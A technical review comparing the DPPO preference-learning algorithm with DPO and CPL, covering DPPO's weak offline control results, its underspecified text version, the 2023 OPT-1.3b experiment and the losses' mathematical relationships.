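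The missing data can't easily explain why DPPO did so much worse than cloning, because cloning had no additional recording either. On all four locomotion tasks, DPPO scored below the worst of the four policies that had produced the data. On HalfCheetah, for example, the worst of those policies had an average return of 76, while DPPO's was −97. A policy that scores so low is probably choosing actions unlike any in the recording. The push away from rejected segments could cause this when segments are scarce, because many states in a rejected segment then have no similar state in a preferred one to pull the policy back. Poorly chosen settings could also be responsible, but Taranovic and colleagues don't list the ones they used for DPPO.

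### Why medium-replay data may be hard for DPPO

DPPO does well on D4RL's medium-expert datasets and poorly on several datasets where good behaviour is rare. One possible but untested explanation is that a segment's imitation weight rises linearly with its rank, so an excellent segment counts only a little more than a fairly good one.

When half of a recording is expert behaviour, that half receives 94% of the positive weight at λ = 0.5, and DPPO mostly imitates the expert. When only the best tenth is good, that tenth receives 28%, and most of the weight goes to mediocre segments. Changing λ doesn't solve the problem, since even at λ = 1 the best tenth receives only 36%.

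IQL doesn't have this restriction. It weights recorded actions exponentially by their estimated advantage, so a few very good actions can dominate. PAWS weights whole segments the same way, and Taranovic and colleagues varied how strongly it favors the best ones. On three tasks with 500 labels, PAWS did best when the weighting was equivalent to using about 10% of the segments, the second-smallest share they tried. With 50 labels, it did better with a larger share.

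Choi and colleagues' medium-expert data partly fit this account. Despite the name, only 50 of the 600 runs in each recording came from an expert doing the same task with the same arrangement of objects, and in 400, half or all of the actions were random. That would explain the low scores on sweeping and hammering, but not DPPO's lead on closing the box.

Another possible cause is that DPPO can't estimate what happens after a segment ends. IQL can learn that an action in a poor run leads to a state from which a better run succeeded, and so combine the good parts of both. This ability should matter most when few runs are good from start to finish, as in medium-replay data. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping DPPO's distance and predictor but making the weights rise more steeply with rank. If scores on medium-replay data then rose to the level of the reward-based methods,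 the weighting would have been the main problem.

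## Language-model fine-tuning, and how DPPO differs from DPO and CPL

An and colleagues also tried fine-tuning a language model with DPPO so that it writes answers people prefer. Here the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, an action is the next token, and a segment is a whole answer.

The usual method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses PPO to train the language model on a reward model's output. An and colleagues replace PPO with DPPO.

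### How the method changes for text

At each step the language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and the predictor picks the better one. DPPO then adjusts the model to raise the preference score for that pair, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$S(\theta)=\mathbb E\big[s(\pi_\theta,y_0,y_1)\big]-\xi\,\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

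Here $y_0$ is the answer the predictor picked, $y_1$ is the other one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and ξ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

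The divergence is zero when both models give every answer to the prompt $x$ the same probability. If the trained model gives each answer it writes twice the probability that the original did, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. An and colleagues drop λ from this version because the penalty already keeps the model from drifting far from the original.

This version is no longer offline, because the model learns from answers it has just written rather than a fixed dataset. If its writing gets worse, the predictor can score the new answers lower at the next step, a correction that a control policy doesn't get when it drifts outside its dataset. The KL penalty is still needed in case the model learns to produce bad answers that the predictor rates highly.

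An and colleagues never define the distance between a language model and a text. Their formula for control tasks subtracts one list of motor commands from another, but tokens can't be subtracted this way. The instructions released with the code for *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* cover only the control tasks.

One natural choice of distance is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. Another is to apply the control formula literally, writing each token as a list of zeros with a single 1. Any two different tokens are then √2 apart, so the expected distance for a token of probability $p$ is √2(1 − $p$). Anyone reproducing the experiment would have to guess which distance was used, and these two would train the model quite differently. For example, if the better answer contains a token that the model gave a probability of 1%, a small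 increase in the network's raw score for that token reduces the log-probability distance about 70 times as much as the literal one.

If the text version used the log-probability distance, it would be close to ordinary reinforcement learning. Without λ, the rank calculation for control tasks gives each answer a weight of $2p-1$, where $p$ is now the share of the model's other answers that it beats. Adjusting the log-probabilities of sampled answers according to these weights is a basic policy-gradient update, the kind that PPO refines, with the answer's rank as the reward.

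An and colleagues argue that replacing PPO removes unnecessary assumptions, such as the reward arriving only at the end of an answer. But DPPO still applies one judgement to the whole answer. If an answer loses a comparison because of one false sentence, the model also becomes less likely to write the true sentences around it.

### The 2023 experiment

An and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-1.3b, an open language model with 1.3 billion parameters, which was small even in 2023. Their predictor was OPT-350m, a smaller model from the same family. They trained it on HH-RLHF, a dataset of 161,000 human comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared DPPO with PPO using the same predictor.

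For the human evaluation, the fine-tuned model and the original each answered a randomly chosen prompt. Three crowd workers each chose the answer they found more helpful, and the majority decided. An and colleagues repeated this 300 times for each method.

| | PPO | DPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward (original model: 3.143) | 4.335 | 4.515 |
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.0091 | 0.0083 |
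| Human win rate over the original model | 66.7% | 69.7% |

DPPO and PPO both clearly improved on the original model, since a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement and the standard error of each figure is about 2.7 points. Their win rates differ by 3 points, with a standard error of about 3.8, so we can't tell from this test which method is better. A gap of that size would need roughly 1,900 trials per method to reach two standard errors. Comparing DPPO's answers directly with PPO's would have been more informative, but An and colleagues compared each only with the original model's.

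The reward figures are weaker evidence because both methods trained against the predictor that produces the reward, so a higher reward may partly reflect the predictor's mistakes. An and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs or the value of ξ. They take DPPO's higher reward and lower divergence as a better trade-off, but to establish that, they would have had to vary ξ for both methods and compare the resulting curves.

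The KL figures are probably averages per token. Pinsker's inequality limits how much a small divergence can change the probability of any outcome. If 0.0083 were the divergence over whole answers, the win rate could be at most about 56%, far below the rate measured from the crowd workers' choices.

An and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. The results are reasonable evidence that DPPO can work about as well as PPO on a small model, if one fills in the missing distance as they did.

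### How DPO avoids a separate reward model

The experiment did not include Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which An and colleagues cite as concurrent work. DPO, CPL and DPPO all minimise a loss of the form $\log(1+e^z)$, which falls towards zero as $z$ becomes more negative. They differ in what goes into $z$ (subscript 0 marks the preferred behaviour and 1 the rejected one):

| Method | $z$ | What it measures |
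|---|---|---|
| DPPO | $d_0-\lambda d_1$ | Distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones |
| DPO | $\beta\rho_1-\beta\rho_0$ | Log of the answer's probability under the trained model divided by that under the original |
| CPL | $\lambda L_1-L_0$ | Summed log-probability of the recorded actions, times a constant α |

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive their loss from the objective that RLHF already uses, which is to maximise the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. For any reward $r$, the best policy is

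$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This multiplies the original model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, but calculating it would mean summing over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by solving the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

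The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when both answers respond to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the formula, with the model being trained in place of $\pi^*$, gives the DPO loss:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=\log\!\big(1+e^{\beta\rho_1-\beta\rho_0}\big),\qquad \rho_i=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)}$$

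Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. Then $z$ is −0.14, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63.

The quantity βρ acts as an implicit reward, so the language model also serves as its own reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any reward has an equivalent of the form βρ that predicts the same preferences and leads to the same best policy.

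### DPPO compared with DPO

DPO learns directly from the pairs that people labelled. Unlike the text version of DPPO, it doesn't need a predictor or generate new answers during training. It therefore takes less compute, but it can learn only from the answers in the dataset.

Both methods' updates use a sigmoid to give more weight to pairs that the policy gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the language model's output could degenerate.

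DPO also has the weakness that λ corrects in DPPO. The original model contributes only a fixed amount to each pair's $z$, so if both answers become ten times less probable, the loss stays the same. Hejna and colleagues give an example with three actions, of which people compared only two and liked them equally. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has the same loss as one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, although the second mostly chooses the action that nobody judged. Their example is about CPL, but it also applies to DPO because DPO's loss depends only on a difference too. The text version of DPPO calculates the KL penalty on the model's own answers, so the penalty would reflect a shift like this.

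If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula and there is enough data, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is the one that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty. An and colleagues designed DPPO's score directly instead of deriving it from such an objective, and they have no theorem on which policy maximises it.

DPO and DPPO treat weak preferences differently. Suppose many people compare two answers, A and B, that the original model finds equally likely, and β is 0.1. If 51% prefer A, the optimal DPO policy chooses A over B about 60% of the time. If 75% prefer A, it chooses A almost always. DPPO uses hard labels and would treat both cases alike, which could be a drawback when opinion is almost evenly split.

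The guarantee matters less when its assumptions fail. DPO is usually trained on one label per pair rather than a preference percentage, and the Bradley-Terry model may describe people's preferences poorly. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found it at least as good as PPO-based RLHF. DPO therefore has better direct evidence on language models than DPPO, although neither group compared the two.

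### CPL is a closer relative

Hejna and colleagues designed CPL for sequences of actions, as in robot control, and based it on a different account of what people judge. In their account, people prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one whose actions fall less short of the best possible ones. Suppose a robot in a maze gets a reward only on reaching the goal. Two segments that both stop short have the same total reward, but one that heads towards the goal has less regret than one that heads away from it.

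An action's advantage is a number for how good it is compared with acting optimally, so a segment with less regret has a higher total advantage. In a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards some randomness, the advantage of an action is α times the log of the probability that the optimal policy gives it. Hejna and colleagues therefore replace the unknown advantage with the log-probability under the policy they are training:

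$$\ell_{\text{CPL}}=\log\!\big(1+e^{\lambda L_1-L_0}\big),\qquad L_i=\alpha\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)$$

(This leaves out a discount for later steps, which Hejna and colleagues set to have no effect in their experiments.) The weight λ comes from DPPO. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy, given unlimited comparisons from people who judge by regret. The proof covers only λ = 1, but their main experiments used λ = 0.5.

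DPO is a special case of CPL in which the two segments being compared start from the same state and each consists of a single action. For language models, that action is the whole answer. CPL can also compare segments that start from different states, as DPPO does.

The link with DPPO is clearest when the policy is Gaussian with a fixed variance, which means that it aims for one action and adds random noise of a set size. Hejna and colleagues used such a policy on Meta-World, where they calculated the log-probability of a recorded action as

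$$\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=-\lVert \pi_\theta(s)-a\rVert_2^2$$

Then $-L$ is a sum of squared distances, and the CPL loss has the same form as DPPO's, except that DPPO averages the distances without squaring them.

Squaring the distances can make CPL overshoot the preferred action, where DPPO would stop at it. For the single motor discussed earlier, with a preferred command of 0.2 and a rejected one of −0.6, DPPO settles at 0.2 when λ = 0.5. CPL settles at 1.0 because, with squared distances, the push away from −0.6 grows with distance. At λ = 0.1, CPL would settle at about 0.29. Training on many pairs should moderate the overshoot.

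The similarity also suggests a partial theory for DPPO. If a policy's log-probability falls in proportion to the plain distance, the CPL loss becomes DPPO's, with α equal to one over the segment length. At λ = 1, DPPO trained on human labels would then have a version of CPL's guarantee, if the optimal policy has this unusual form. The actual algorithm departs further from the theory because it uses λ below 1 and the predictor's all-or-nothing labels.

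For the D4RL tests, Hejna and colleagues reused DPPO's code and predictor but changed the loss and made the policy probabilistic. CPL averaged 84.8 on the four Hopper and walker datasets, compared with the 85.0 published for DPPO. The comparison favours CPL because they reported the peak of the averaged learning curve. Still, the choice between these losses seems to matter little on those tasks when the predictor is the same.

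### Which methods are in use

DPO is more widely used than DPPO or CPL. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reviews it, and *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies it to a pre-trained language model. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* describes many variants of DPO and a fierce debate over whether DPO or reinforcement learning is better for learning from preferences.

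Simplicity is a large part of DPO's appeal. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that RLHF with PPO has to coordinate four models: the model in training, the original, the reward model and a critic that estimates future reward. DPO needs only the model in training and the original. The text version of DPPO would need those two plus the predictor.

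According to the same survey, DPO may explore less varied answers than reinforcement learning, it can exploit response length, and wrong labels can distort the policy. DPPO could help with exploration because its model writes new answers throughout training. It would help less with wrong labels, since a predictor trained on them could repeat the error in every new pair.

CPL has mainly influenced research on control. *Policy-Labeled Preference Learning* combines regret with the DPO framework and tests the result on continuous control. It addresses a problem with methods that assume an optimal policy produced the recorded behaviour. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), another preference-learning method, cites CPL, though a citation is only weak evidence of use.

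Control researchers mostly use DPPO as a baseline, as in the tests by Choi, Yang, Taranovic and their colleagues. There is no clear sign that anyone has used its text version since 2023. The text version would be difficult to use because its distance is undefined, and any use would be hard to trace because other methods share its acronym.
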